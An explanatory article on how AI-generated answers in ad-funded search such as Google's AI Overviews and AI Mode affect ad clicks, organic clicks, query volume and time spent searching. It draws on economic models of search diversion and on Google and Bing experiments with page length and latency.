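# AI answers in ad-funded search: incentives, clicks and time spent searching

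## How ad-funded search earns money and where AI answers enter

Web search engines such as Google and Bing are free to use and earn most of their search revenue from advertising. A person types a query, and the engine returns a results page that lists links to outside websites, sometimes with paid links above or below them. Since 2024, Google has also put an AI-generated passage, which it calls an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages. Since 2025, it has offered AI Mode, a conversational form of search in which a generated answer replaces the list of links. Microsoft has also built generative AI into Bing.

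A search engine that answers a question directly saves the user a visit to another website. The user may also search less and so see fewer ads. The effects on the engine, the websites and the user depend on four quantities: clicks to websites, clicks on ads, the number of searches, and the time spent searching. These are easy to confuse, but they can change in different directions.

### The ad auction

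An advertiser chooses the kinds of query its ads should appear for, sets a budget, and names the most it will pay for a click. When someone makes a matching search, the engine runs an automatic auction among the interested advertisers to decide which ads appear and in what order. The engine usually earns nothing just for showing an ad. Google makes money only when a user clicks, according to *How Google Search ads work* (Kantak, 2020), a post on the company's blog. A click on a paid link is an ad click. A click from the results page to an outside website that did not pay for its link is an organic click, and it brings the engine no direct income.

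Google chooses the winning ad by its relevance to the search and the quality of the ad and the advertiser's website, as well as by the bid, so the highest bid does not always win. According to Kantak, the winner often pays less than it bid, sometimes much less. A search engine that sells clicks has reason to want such rules, because an ad that few people click earns it little even if the bid is high. In a simplified auction with invented numbers, two shoe shops compete for one slot on the query "sneakers". Shop A bids $4 a click, but only 2 in every 100 people who see its ad will click on it. Shop B bids $2, and 6 in 100 will click. Showing A's ad is worth at most $4 × 0.02, or 8 cents per search, while showing B's is worth up to $2 × 0.06, or 12 cents, so B gets the slot. If the engine charges B only enough to match A's 8 cents per search, B pays 8 cents divided by 0.06, or about $1.33 a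 click. Real auctions have more inputs, but the same reasoning applies.

Competition among advertisers keeps the price up. Without Shop A, Shop B would pay only the minimum the engine sets. The engine's market position also affects the price. In August 2024, a US federal court held that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that go with it. In a later opinion on remedies, the court recounted that Google's exclusive distribution contracts had allowed it to raise text ad prices without meaningful competitive constraint (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

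Most searches do not lead to a contested auction. Nearly all of Google's search ads appear on queries with commercial intent, such as Kantak's examples "sneakers", "t-shirt" and "plumber". Few advertisers have a reason to pay for a click from someone who wants to know when Abraham Lincoln was born, because that person is not about to buy anything. Kantak reported that over the four years to late 2020, 80% of Google searches had no ads at the top of the results, the most valuable position, and fewer than 5% had four top text ads. These figures are old and come from Google itself. They also cover only the top of the page, so the share of searches with an ad anywhere may have been higher.

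The share also moves with the economy. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, people saw on average 40% fewer top text ads per search than a year before. Kantak attributed the drop to advertisers cutting their budgets and users searching less for things to buy, neither of which required Google to change its rules.

### Search revenue as a product

It helps to write the engine's search revenue over some period as six factors multiplied together:

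**search revenue = users × sessions per user × searches per session × share of searches that show ads × ad clicks per such search × price per click**

A session is a period of search activity that ends after a set time without activity, often 30 minutes, so sessions per user measures how often people come back. The product of the first three factors is query volume, the total number of searches, and the product of the last three is the revenue from an average search.

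The table gives each factor an invented value for one month at an imaginary search engine. It also lists ways an AI answer at the top of the page could raise or lower each factor.

| Factor | Invented value | An AI answer could raise it if | An AI answer could lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | good answers win people over from rival engines and chatbots | bad answers drive people away |
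| Sessions per user | 20 | quick answers make small questions worth asking | people stop trusting what they read and come back less |
| Searches per session | 2 | a summary prompts follow-up questions | one answer settles what used to take several reworded queries |
| Share of searches that show ads | 20% | follow-up questions turn towards products, or the engine opens new ad slots around the answer | the additional searches are ones no advertiser wants |
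| Ad clicks per such search | 0.15 | the answer pushes organic links down the page while ads stay in view | the user reads the answer and leaves |
| Price per click | $1.50 | the people who still click are closer to buying, so advertisers bid more | clicks lead to fewer sales, so advertisers bid less |

A million users who each have 20 sessions a month, with 2 searches per session, make 40 million searches a month. A fifth of those searches, 8 million, show ads. Searches with ads get an average of 0.15 ad clicks each, or 1.2 million in total. At $1.50 per click, the search engine earns $1.8 million a month, or 4.5 cents per search.

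Suppose the engine adds AI answers. People come back 5% more often, so sessions per user rise from 20 to 21. They need fewer tries to find what they want, so searches per session fall from 2 to 1.9. On pages with ads, ad clicks per page fall by a tenth, from 0.15 to 0.135. Query volume is almost unchanged at 39.9 million, but ad clicks drop to about 1.08 million and revenue drops 10% to about $1.62 million. The average click would have to cost about $1.67 to make up the loss through price alone. That could happen if the lost clicks came mostly from people who were only browsing, because the remaining clicks would be worth more to advertisers, who would bid more for them. Because the factors affect one another, a forecast that changes one and holds the other five constant will often be wrong.

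The mix of queries matters just as much. If AI answers brought in 2 million additional searches in the first month, all of them questions like the one about Lincoln, which carry no ads, query volume would rise by 5%. The share of searches with ads would fall from 20% to about 19%, and revenue would stay at $1.8 million. A search engine can therefore truthfully report record search volume and earn nothing from the increase. Similarly, an AI answer on a query that never carried ads may take clicks away from websites, but it can't reduce ad clicks on that page. Multiplying averages across all queries hides these differences, so it is safer to calculate revenue separately for commercial and informational queries and add the results.

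By this calculation, an ad-funded search engine risks more revenue by fully answering queries that advertisers bid on than queries they don't. A full answer to a query without ads can still reduce later revenue if it prevents a commercial search that would have followed, or increase it by bringing the user back. The calculation covers only revenue, and a profit calculation would also have to subtract the cost of the computing power used to generate answers.

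SE Ranking, a maker of search marketing software, found text ads on 29.45% of the commercial queries it analyzed in AI Mode, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries*. This figure is not directly comparable with Kantak's one in five for ordinary search in 2020, because Kantak's figure covers all searches and SE Ranking sampled only US commercial searches where text ads could appear. The consultant Aleyda Solis examined about 16,000 US queries using click estimates from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. In the year to January 2026, text ads' share of clicks rose by 7 to 13 percentage points while classic organic results lost 11 to 23 points, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Text Ad Click Share Rises Sharply In Some Verticals*. These changes are consistent with the idea that ads can gain clicks as organic links lose them, but the data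 do not attribute clicks to AI Overviews, and other changes to the page over that year could have contributed.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview is a few sentences or paragraphs, with links to supporting pages, on the same results page as the ordinary links and any ads. In the remedies trial, one witness called it a "brief natural language description of what the search engine found". Users do not have to ask for an AI Overview, whereas they choose to open a chatbot. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) emphasises this difference and suggests that many readers may not realise a machine wrote the text.

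Google has told website owners that Overviews appear only when its systems judge them "additive to classic Search". They appeared for 13.7% of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues sampled, while Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives estimates of 43% and 48% of all queries.

AI Mode has its own tab, next to Images, Videos and Shopping. It gives users generated prose with supporting links instead of a ranked list, and they can ask follow-up questions in the same session (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). Since May 2026, users have also been able to type a follow-up question directly under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode without losing the context, as Google announced in *A new era for AI Search*.

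Both products depend on a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Used alone in search, such a model lacks information newer than its training data and can produce plausible but false statements. To address these problems, Google uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches current web pages and the model then writes from them. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's account of the steps.

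To produce an AI Overview, Google first runs the query through its ordinary ranking system. Google's systems check that the results are relevant and pass snippets of the pages to the model. The model may also run further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example for site owners, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns", ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The model then writes a response from the retrieved material and links to pages that support it. Other systems choose which of those links to display and whether to show them as small icons in the text, grouped cards or a carousel.

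AI Overviews use material from websites to write answers that may make visiting those websites unnecessary. The pages an Overview links to also need not rank for the query the user typed. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear among the first-page results shown alongside them, which they take as a sign that Google selects Overview sources by a separate mechanism. Fan-out could explain at least part of this difference, since a page that ranks well for "best herbicides for lawns" can be cited in an answer to a question about weeds.

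Google announced an opt-in trial named Search Generative Experience in May 2023. A year later it renamed the feature AI Overviews and launched it in the United States. AI Overviews had reached more than 100 countries by the end of October 2024 and more than 200 countries and territories by May 2025. Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025 and released it more widely that May. Ads started to appear in AI Mode answers late in 2025, according to Search Engine Land.

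In May 2026 Google said AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users. That figure is a poor guide to AI Mode's share of searches, because it counts someone who uses AI Mode once a month the same as someone who uses it every day. In October 2026 AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). In November Google made a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Later that month it turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch between AI Mode and regular search (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). AI Mode's lower ad earnings were one reason given for a second straight quarter of slowing growth in Google's search revenue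 (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*).

### Four quantities that can move apart

The weedy lawn can serve as an example, again with invented details. Without an AI Overview, a gardener makes one search, opens two gardening websites, reads for eight minutes and stops. With one, the same gardener reads a summary that recommends a type of weedkiller. The gardener now worries about whether it is safe for dogs, so searches again, reads a second summary, then searches for a brand and clicks on a shop's ad. This takes six minutes in total.

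| | Without an AI Overview | With an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks | 2 | 0 |
| Ad clicks | 0 | 1 |
| Searches | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two gardening websites have each lost a visit, the search engine has sold an ad click, and the gardener has saved two minutes. Other outcomes are just as easy to imagine. If the first summary had been enough, there would have been one search, no ad or organic clicks, and perhaps one minute of reading. If the gardener had distrusted the summary and checked it against both websites, they would have kept their organic clicks and the gardener would have spent more time.

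Across a whole population, organic clicks can also fall even as people search more. Total organic clicks equal the number of searches multiplied by organic clicks per search. Suppose 1,000 searches used to produce 600 organic clicks. Summaries then increase searches by 2%, to 1,020, while organic clicks per search fall from 0.60 to 0.45. Websites now receive 459 clicks, nearly a quarter fewer. A 2% rise in searches offsets only about a 2% fall in clicks per search.

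That 2% is close to a real figure. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified in the remedies trial that US queries had grown by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews arrived. The court also noted some evidence that features of this kind had reduced users' interactions with organic results. Both can be true, as the arithmetic shows, but neither establishes what AI Overviews caused. Queries may have grown for unrelated reasons. Reid also agreed that people who use AI Overviews search more, but people who search a lot will see more of them anyway.

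According to an internal Google document that the court also cited, pages linked from an AI Overview get more clicks than they would have as ordinary links for the same query. This too can be true while organic clicks fall overall, if the few cited pages gain less than the other pages lose. For a single publisher, referral traffic (the visits its own site receives from the search engine) is what matters, and it can rise in a year when the total falls.

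Clicks and queries are both hard to count. Studies of clicks often report zero-click searches, in which the user clicks no link to an outside website, but they differ on exactly what to include. The count can include both people who gave up in frustration and people who found the answer in the summary. Query volume has become harder to interpret since search turned conversational. Goodwin reports that the average number of prompts per session in AI Mode more than doubled between January and October 2026. If each prompt counts as a search, volume can grow because people now split one request into several messages, even if they aren't looking for more information than before. The model's own fan-out searches do not belong in the revenue product, since no person sees a results page for them.

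Time spent searching is the measure closest to the user's interest and the hardest to get from a search engine's records. An engine can log when a query arrived and when the next click came, but not when the person has an answer good enough to act on, which is when the search ends. A quick search can also end with a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews down into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them, mostly because the pages did not address the point. A reader who trusts such a claim finishes sooner than one who opens the cited page to check it, but checking gives the website a visit.

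## Economic models of answer quality under advertising

The worry that advertising would bias search is older than Google's advertising business. In 1998, Brin and Page described their Stanford prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their example was a search for "cellular phone", for which one of the prototype's top results was a study of how phone use distracts drivers. A user might find that study useful, but it wouldn't help a company sell phones, so an engine that depended on phone ads would have a reason to rank it lower.

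Economists later built formal models of this problem to work out how good search results will be when the search engine, its users and its advertisers all act in their own interest. The models don't measure what any real engine does, but they help to identify when providing good free results is profitable. Most of them predate AI answers and describe pages of links, so applying them to a generated answer takes some further reasoning.

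### Free results that compete with ads

Better free results attract more people to a search engine but give each of them less reason to click an ad. White (2013), in *Search Engines*, studied this trade-off for a monopoly engine that charges sellers of one product a fee to appear. The engine sets the fee, sellers decide whether to pay it, and users decide whether a search is worth the effort. Users who search learn how much they want the product, then buy it or leave. Sellers keep joining until the fee uses up their profit, so the engine collects everything its advertisers earn from these users.

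The engine therefore has an interest in the product's price. A higher price brings in more profit per sale, but people who expect high prices don't bother to search. White found that the engine does best when

**(price − cost) / price = 1 / (search elasticity + purchase elasticity)**

The search elasticity is the percentage fall in the number of searchers when the price rises by 1%, and the purchase elasticity is the corresponding fall in the share of searchers who buy. A monopolist selling to people already in its shop would consider only the purchase elasticity and charge more. The engine keeps the price down by letting several advertisers compete. If search costs and valuations are spread evenly across users, the best number of advertisers is three.

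White then supposed that better free results bring in additional sellers who pay the engine nothing. Some are shops that rank well, and others are information sites with their own shop links and ads. In one worked example, which allows fractions of a seller, a product costs nothing to make and buyers value it at anything from 0 to 1. If quality has a weak effect on how many people search (0.2 on White's scale), the engine does best with four sellers, a sixth of whom don't pay, and the price is 0.20. With a stronger effect (0.5), the best number is seven sellers, a third of whom don't pay, and the price falls to 0.125. In the second case, the engine gives up a third of the sales because good free results bring in enough additional searchers to make up for the loss.

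How much the engine loses depends on what the free results contain. Someone may need to know which cartridge fits their water filter before buying one. The engine may lose an ad click by ranking a blog highly if the blog both answers the question and links to a shop, whereas a user who finds the answer on a noncommercial page returns to the engine ready to buy. White suggests this as a reason why Wikipedia, which carries no ads, so often appears near the top of the results. An AI answer that names the right cartridge without linking to a shop would have the same effect as the noncommercial page. By this reasoning, AI answers could take organic clicks from blogs without reducing the engine's ad clicks, and could even increase them.

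Google also sells ads on other companies' websites, which has the opposite effect. White discusses Google's 2007 purchase of DoubleClick, a firm that placed such ads. A search engine that earns money when users visit outside sites has more reason to send them to good ones, and loses some income when an AI answer keeps them away.

White also found a distortion unrelated to favouring advertisers. Higher quality earns the engine money by attracting more searchers, so the engine designs for people who might otherwise not search, such as novices. It ignores how much its regular users would value an improvement. The engine therefore spends too much on quality if novices value it more than the average user does, and too little if they value it less.

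*Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines* (Taylor, 2013) models two engines that, unlike a monopoly, can lose users to each other. An earlier version, in Taylor's *Essays on New Internet Marketplaces*, sets out the details. Each engine shows one organic link and one ad, and each link has some probability of meeting the user's need. Users know these probabilities. Visiting an engine and clicking a link each take a little effort, and users stop once they have what they want. The engines earn money only from ad clicks. Better organic links cost nothing to provide, so if an engine offers poor ones, ad revenue must be the reason.

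Suppose the ad satisfies 60% of users, and both engines offer an equally good organic link. Users have no reason to prefer one engine over the other, or the ad over the organic link. If they split evenly between the engines and click the ad first, each engine gets an ad click from half of all users. Now suppose one engine improves its organic link to satisfy 61%. Everyone visits that engine first and clicks the organic link first, and only the 39% who are not satisfied go on to click the ad. The engine's visitors double, but the share of all users who click its ad falls from 50% to 39%, so neither engine will make the improvement, even though it is free.

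The low-quality outcome depends on undecided users clicking the ad first. If they always chose the organic link, an engine would gain by improving it. More rivals also make the low-quality outcome harder to sustain, because each engine starts with fewer users and has more to gain by attracting everyone. With two engines, it holds only if the ads satisfy at least 50% of users, and with five, at least 80%.

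Taylor's model also allows for better organic links, but their quality can have a ceiling, because if both engines' organic links are very good, a user whom the first one fails will try the other engine's organic link before any ad. The ceiling is the ad's quality multiplied by (visit effort + click effort) / click effort. If a visit takes a quarter as much effort as a click, and ads satisfy 60% of users, organic links will satisfy at most 75%, however good the technology gets. The ceiling rises when switching engines takes more effort. If it exceeds what is technically possible, the engines compete to offer the best links they can. In Taylor's basic model, organic links are never worse than ads when an engine has at least one rival, while a monopolist makes them better than its ads only if it must do so to get people to search at all.

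### Detours and imperfect matches

Supermarkets often put milk and bread at the back so that shoppers walk past everything else. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) calls this search diversion and applies the idea to magazines, shopping malls and search engines. In the model, an intermediary knows which of two stores each visitor would prefer and chooses how often to send people to that store first. Visitors sent to the other store first may buy something there before moving on. More diversion means more store visits per person, but fewer people use the intermediary because they can see that its directions are poor.

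Whether diversion is profitable depends on how much the intermediary earns from visits to people's preferred stores compared with visits to their second choices. If search effort is evenly distributed across visitors, some diversion is profitable whenever visits to second choices earn the intermediary more. Only ad clicks earn money on a results page, so the model predicts at least some diversion of users who prefer the organic result.

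Hagiu and Jullien distinguish diverting users from slowing them down. In their model, the intermediary always wants each step to take as little effort as possible, because people will then take more steps. A search engine can make pages load quickly while still arranging them so that users pass ads on the way to what they wanted. Faster steps may therefore leave the total time spent searching unchanged.

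Diversion can affect the ads too. In *Search Advertising*, de Cornière (2015) left out organic links and asked how well an engine would match users with advertisers. In the model, users click on ads one at a time, each click takes effort, and they stop when an offer is good enough. Letting advertisers choose keywords means users click less, find products closer to what they want, and pay lower markups because they expect the next ad to be relevant too.

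Perfect matching isn't in the engine's interest, even if it costs nothing. If every ad fits equally well, a user has no reason to look at a second one except to find a lower price. Each seller can then charge slightly more than the others without losing visitors, since looking elsewhere takes effort. Prices rise to the monopoly level, and users who foresee this don't search. Some mismatch is therefore needed for users to search at all. The engine may prefer even more mismatch than advertisers' own keyword choices would produce, because a user who expects the next ad to be a poor fit will accept a higher price now. As in Hagiu and Jullien's model, the engine accepts fewer users in return for more revenue from each.

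### The value of a returning user

Taylor's model covers one need per user, so a user who gets a perfect answer and never clicks an ad is worth nothing to the engine. In practice, that user may come back tomorrow to look for a hotel. A small model can include this. Let *a* be the completeness of the answer, *r(a)* the average revenue from a visit, and *p(a)* the probability that the user returns after each visit. The engine earns *r* on the first visit, *r* again with probability *p*, again with probability *p²*, and so on. The sum is the user's lifetime value:

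**V(a) = r + pr + p²r + … = r(a) / (1 − p(a))**

The table compares a short answer with a fuller one that reduces revenue per visit by 5%. All the values are invented.

| | Revenue per visit, *r* | Probability of return, *p* | Lifetime value, *V* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.00 | 0.900 | 10.00 | |
| Fuller answer, large effect on return | 0.95 | 0.910 | 10.56 | about +5.6% |
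| Fuller answer, small effect on return | 0.95 | 0.902 | 9.69 | about −3% |

The fuller answer pays if it reduces the share of users who leave by a larger proportion than it reduces revenue per visit. When *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the share who leave falls from 10% to 9%, a reduction of one tenth, which outweighs the 5% loss in revenue per visit. When *p* rises to 0.902, the share falls to 9.8%, a reduction of one fiftieth, which does not. The fuller answer breaks even when *p* rises to 0.905. The formula leaves out new users and assumes that neither *r* nor *p* changes over time.

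The same answer can therefore be profitable for one company and unprofitable for another. Suppose that 10% of a monopolist's users leave after each visit, 9.8% because they have nothing more to search for and 0.2% because the answer was poor. Even a perfect answer can't raise *p* above 0.902, so the monopolist is better off with the short one. At a firm with strong rivals, perhaps 3% of users leave to find better answers elsewhere. A fuller answer that keeps a third of them raises *p* from 0.90 to 0.91, which is enough to cover its cost.

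Competition can also force a search engine to offer answers that reduce its profits. Suppose a competitor introduces fuller answers first, and the engine's *p* drops from 0.90 to 0.88. If the engine does nothing, its value per user falls from 10 to 8.33. If it matches the competitor, *p* returns to 0.90 but revenue per visit falls by 5%, so its value per user is 9.5. Matching is the better choice, though the engine earns less than it did before either company had fuller answers. A search engine that loses users to chatbots could be in this position.

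Bing's experiments and a quality study that Google ran in 2020 both provide evidence on how strongly *p* responds to quality. There are also theoretical reasons why rivals may not always make it respond. In *When Competition Fails to Optimize Quality*, Stucke and Ezrachi asked how a search engine could let its free results get worse when users can easily try another. They started with network effects, where a service improves as more people use it. A search engine can learn from its users' clicks, so the largest one may be able to let quality slip somewhat before a smaller rival catches up.

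Users also have to notice the difference. Taylor assumes they know how good each engine's links are, perhaps because they search often. Hagiu and Jullien assume the intermediary announces its accuracy and keeps to it. They point out that if users couldn't observe accuracy, the intermediary would gain by reducing it once they had decided to use it. AI answers make this problem worse if readers can't tell what was left out.

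Competition for advertisers can further weaken the pressure to serve users well. In *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) found that competing platforms divert users at least as much as a monopolist, and more when they compete for advertising than when they compete for users. In De Cornière's model, competition lowers advertising fees and benefits consumers if each advertiser uses only one engine. If all advertisers use every engine, an engine gains no advertisers by lowering its fee, and the outcome is worse for society than under monopoly. More engines therefore help users most when users can recognise a better answer and switch engines to get it.

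### Ads inside generated answers

White and Taylor could treat the free result and the ad as separate links, but an AI answer can combine them. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes static ads, which a company places alongside the model's output, from generative ads, which become part of it. Users can skip a static ad and read the answer, but a generative ad changes the answer because the model also writes from sponsored material that the system would not otherwise have retrieved. A person who asks how to remove a wine stain might then read an answer built around a sponsor's stain remover.

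*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) models when a company should put ads in its answers. For each question from a non-paying user, the company chooses a response with or without an ad. The user then reads it or goes elsewhere, for instance to a competing service. The company earns ad revenue only if the user reads a response with an ad, but it pays the computing cost either way.

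The model keeps two running totals for each user. One counts good experiences with ad-free answers, which make the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The other counts exposure to ads, which makes the user more likely to leave for good. The best policy is to show an ad only if its immediate revenue exceeds the future income that an ad-free answer would add. For example, if an ad would bring in 2 cents but leaving it out would add 3 cents of future income, the company should leave it out.

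The cutoff favours ads when advertisers pay a lot for a question or when the user doesn't mind ads. Competition shifts it towards ad-free answers, because annoyed users can switch to a rival. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers more slowly. Removing the ads later did not make up for this, which is unsurprising because users who leave never return in the model. The simulations can't establish that ads in answers drive real people away, because the model assumes it.

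Their model has the same main trade-off as the lifetime-value formula, but the company in it chooses whether to add an ad, while the completeness of the answer stays fixed. A company could follow the ad-free policy and still have a reason to leave out details that would save the user a later commercial search.

### Publishers' incentive to keep writing

A search engine's answers also depend on the pages they draw on, and many publishers pay for writing those pages by showing ads to visitors. Suppose an article costs $200 to produce and earns 2 cents per visit. It needs 10,000 visits to break even, so a publisher who expects 12,000 visits, worth $240, will produce it. If AI answers reduce expected visits by 40%, to 7,200, expected revenue falls to $144 and the publisher won't produce it. Existing articles stay online, so answer quality may take time to decline, especially on subjects where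 the facts rarely change.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) warns that this could eventually leave AI search short of good material, and recommends licensing deals, payment each time a company's software fetches a page, or a share of revenue. In the example, a payment of $56 would be enough to get the article written, or 0.28 cents per answer if the engine used the article in 20,000 answers.

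An engine may be unwilling to pay even such a small amount if its competitors can use the article for free. Each company benefits immediately from its own fuller answers, while all of them share the loss of future articles. Competition can therefore improve answers for users now but weaken the incentive to maintain the sources. A monopolist would bear more of the loss itself, so it has more reason to keep publishers in business, provided it looks far enough ahead.

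Publishers can limit this free-riding by blocking companies that don't pay. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes two systems that let publishers charge for access, one from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and one from Amazon. But it argues that an article or web page is the wrong unit to price, because an AI answer may use a single fact from a long report. It proposes paying for blocks of information, which are short statements that publishers can read and check. Under such a system, a publisher's income would not depend on its organic clicks. The system would also have to settle who gets paid when ten websites carry the same fact but only one did the reporting.

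Payment also affects what publishers choose to write. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) extends earlier models in which publishers compete for a high rank in search results. In its model, documents and questions are points in a mathematical space, with similar texts close together. The AI system selects documents, generates an answer and credits some of the publishers. Publishers want exposure, so they may change their documents to make a citation more likely, although a citation that nobody clicks earns them no ad revenue. The chance of being cited gives them a reason to rewrite existing material to suit common questions, which may be cheaper than finding out something new.

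### Subscriptions and the cost of each query

Hagiu and Jullien (2013) found that platforms that charge users an access fee divert them less than platforms that can't or don't. When detours put a user off, a platform that charges for access also loses that user's fee, so it has less reason to divert users.

Subscriptions also change the value of each additional search. The imaginary search engine in the previous section earned 4.5 cents per search. Suppose that generating an answer costs 1 cent. If a better answer saves the user one average search, the ad-funded engine loses 3.5 cents, while a company that charges a flat monthly fee saves 1 cent. The subscription company therefore has a direct reason to answer the question in one search, which would also save the user time. The difference is smaller for questions that carry no ads, because each of those searches also costs the ad-funded engine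 1 cent. It answers them mainly to keep people coming back.

But a flat fee gives the company a reason to economise on its answers. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 400 questions, which cost the company 1 cent each to answer. The total cost is $4, and the company keeps $16. If fuller answers cost 2 cents each but reduce the number of questions to 250, the total cost rises to $5 and the company keeps $15, or 6.25% less. By the rule from the lifetime-value model, the fuller answers are more profitable only if the cancellation rate falls by more than 6.25%, for instance from 5% of subscribers a month to below about 4.7%. Someone who asks 3,000 short questions a month costs the company $30 and pays $20. The company would like to limit that person's use, or answer with a cheaper and perhaps worse model.

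White's point about novices also applies to subscription companies, since the economist Michael Spence first made it about monopolists that charge their customers. A subscription company gains from improvements that persuade people to sign up or stay, but gains little from improving the service for people who would have paid anyway.

Many companies show ads to free users and sell an ad-free version. In Zhang and colleagues' model, seeing more ads makes free users more likely to leave, but also lowers the amount of good experience they need before they subscribe. Such a company can therefore gain from making the free version somewhat annoying, as long as enough of the annoyed users pay instead of switching to a rival. If the computing needed to answer a free user's questions costs more than the ads bring in, that user is worth keeping only for the chance of a later subscription.

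## Search engines' own experiments on page length, speed, result quality and ad load

In the lifetime-value formula from the previous section, a fuller answer is profitable if it brings back enough users to make up for the revenue lost per visit. A search engine can measure both effects with a controlled experiment, also called an A/B test. It splits users at random into two groups, changes something for one group, and compares what the two groups do. Because the split is random, any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

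Between 2006 and 2015, Google and Microsoft described several experiments on their search results pages. The experiments varied features that an AI answer also affects, such as how much there is to read, how long the page takes to load and how well the results meet the user's need. None of them included AI answers. Most measured the number of searches, and some also measured ad revenue or ad clicks.

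### Thirty results instead of ten

Google once asked users whether they wanted 10, 20 or 30 results on a page, and they chose 30. It then gave some of them 30 in experiments that each ran for about eight weeks. Searches fell by 20% and ad revenue fell in proportion, according to *Marissa Mayer on Googley Lessons*, a blog report of a November 2006 conference talk by Mayer, a Google vice president.

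Mayer blamed the drop on the delay. Google took 0.4 seconds to generate a page with 10 results and 0.9 seconds for one with 30, according to notes by Greg Linden that Hamilton quotes in *The Cost of Latency*. Mayer concluded that users had really wanted more results "in the same amount of time", according to Gawker's *Liveblogging Google VP Marissa Mayer at the Web 2.0 Summit*. The details varied when she told the story again. InternetNews' *Google's Spartan Design a Lucky Break* gives load times of one second and about two seconds, and a summary of a 2009 talk puts the drop at 25%. The 20% figure comes from a talk and is therefore best treated as approximate.

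Google later tested the effect of delay alone. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports a series of experiments in which Google's servers paused for a fraction of a second while answering some users' searches, without changing the search results.

| When the server paused | Length of pause | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doing anything | 50 ms | 4 weeks | no effect reported |
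| Before doing anything | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After sending the top of the page | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After sending the top of the page | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After sending the ads | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

These effects are small. Someone who makes 300 searches a month would make about two fewer with the longest delay. But the effects grew over time. Users who were in the 400 ms experiment from the start made 0.44% fewer searches than the control group in the first three weeks and 0.74% fewer in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, they still made 0.21% fewer.

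Delay alone is unlikely to explain a 20% drop. Going from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds adds 500 ms. If the effect is proportional to the delay, the later and larger of Brutlag's two figures for 400 ms implies a loss of about 0.9%, less than a twentieth of what Mayer reported. An experiment at Bing makes it doubtful that the effect grows faster than the delay. According to Hamilton, a two-second slowdown there reduced queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%. That delay was four times as long as Google's, yet the loss of searches was less than a tenth of the 20% drop. The comparison isn't exact, because a browser also takes longer to draw 30 results than 10, so users may have waited longer than the time Google measured on its servers.

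Another of Mayer's examples has the same problem. Google added a small shopping-cart icon to its results, which made the page 2% slower, and searches per user fell by 2%. If the page took 400 ms, the icon added about 8 ms. Brutlag reported no effect from a 50 ms delay, so the icon itself probably changed what people did.

Longer pages could also have reduced searches by taking more effort to read. The 2006 report of Mayer's talk mentions the extra time users spent both receiving and reviewing the results. People who spend longer on each page may run out of time or patience for further searches.

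Another possibility is that Google counted each page of results as a search. Suppose 1,000 queries lead to 1,250 page views, made up of 1,000 first pages and 250 second or third pages. If every first page holds 30 results and people no longer need the later pages, the count falls by 20%, even though people have run as many queries and looked at as many results. Readers of the 2006 report raised this objection in the comments. However, the 2009 summary that Hamilton reproduces describes a fall in "first result page searches". If Google counted only first pages, fewer requests for later pages can't explain the drop. But that wording is a listener's, and Google may have counted differently.

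People may also have found what they wanted sooner. Schwartz, in *How Google Tests & Tests Search Interfaces*, suggested that users who fail on the first page tend to reword their query instead of opening the second page. If results 11 to 30 are already on the first page, some of these users no longer need to reword their query. This could explain part of the drop. To explain all of it, a fifth of all searches would have to be rewordings that a longer page prevents, which seems like a lot.

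The longer page made search worse for users if they gave up because of the delay or the amount of reading, but better if they needed to reword their searches less often. Searches and ad revenue fell by 20% either way, so Google had a commercial reason to keep ten results. One commenter, Merijn Terheggen, suspected that this was the real motive, because people who reach the end of the organic results often look at the ads next, and a longer list makes them more likely to leave through an organic link first.

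An experiment could have separated most of these effects by showing some users 30 results without the delay and others 10 results with it. To show 30 results without the delay, another commenter proposed displaying the first 10 at the usual speed and adding the rest while the user reads.

The two-second slowdown at Bing also made users respond more slowly, perhaps because their attention wandered during the wait. Users lost almost two seconds for each second of delay, according to DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance*. Delays did less harm when Bing displayed part of the page quickly. An engine that needs a few seconds to generate an AI answer could likewise limit the harm by showing the ordinary links first.

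### Continuous scrolling

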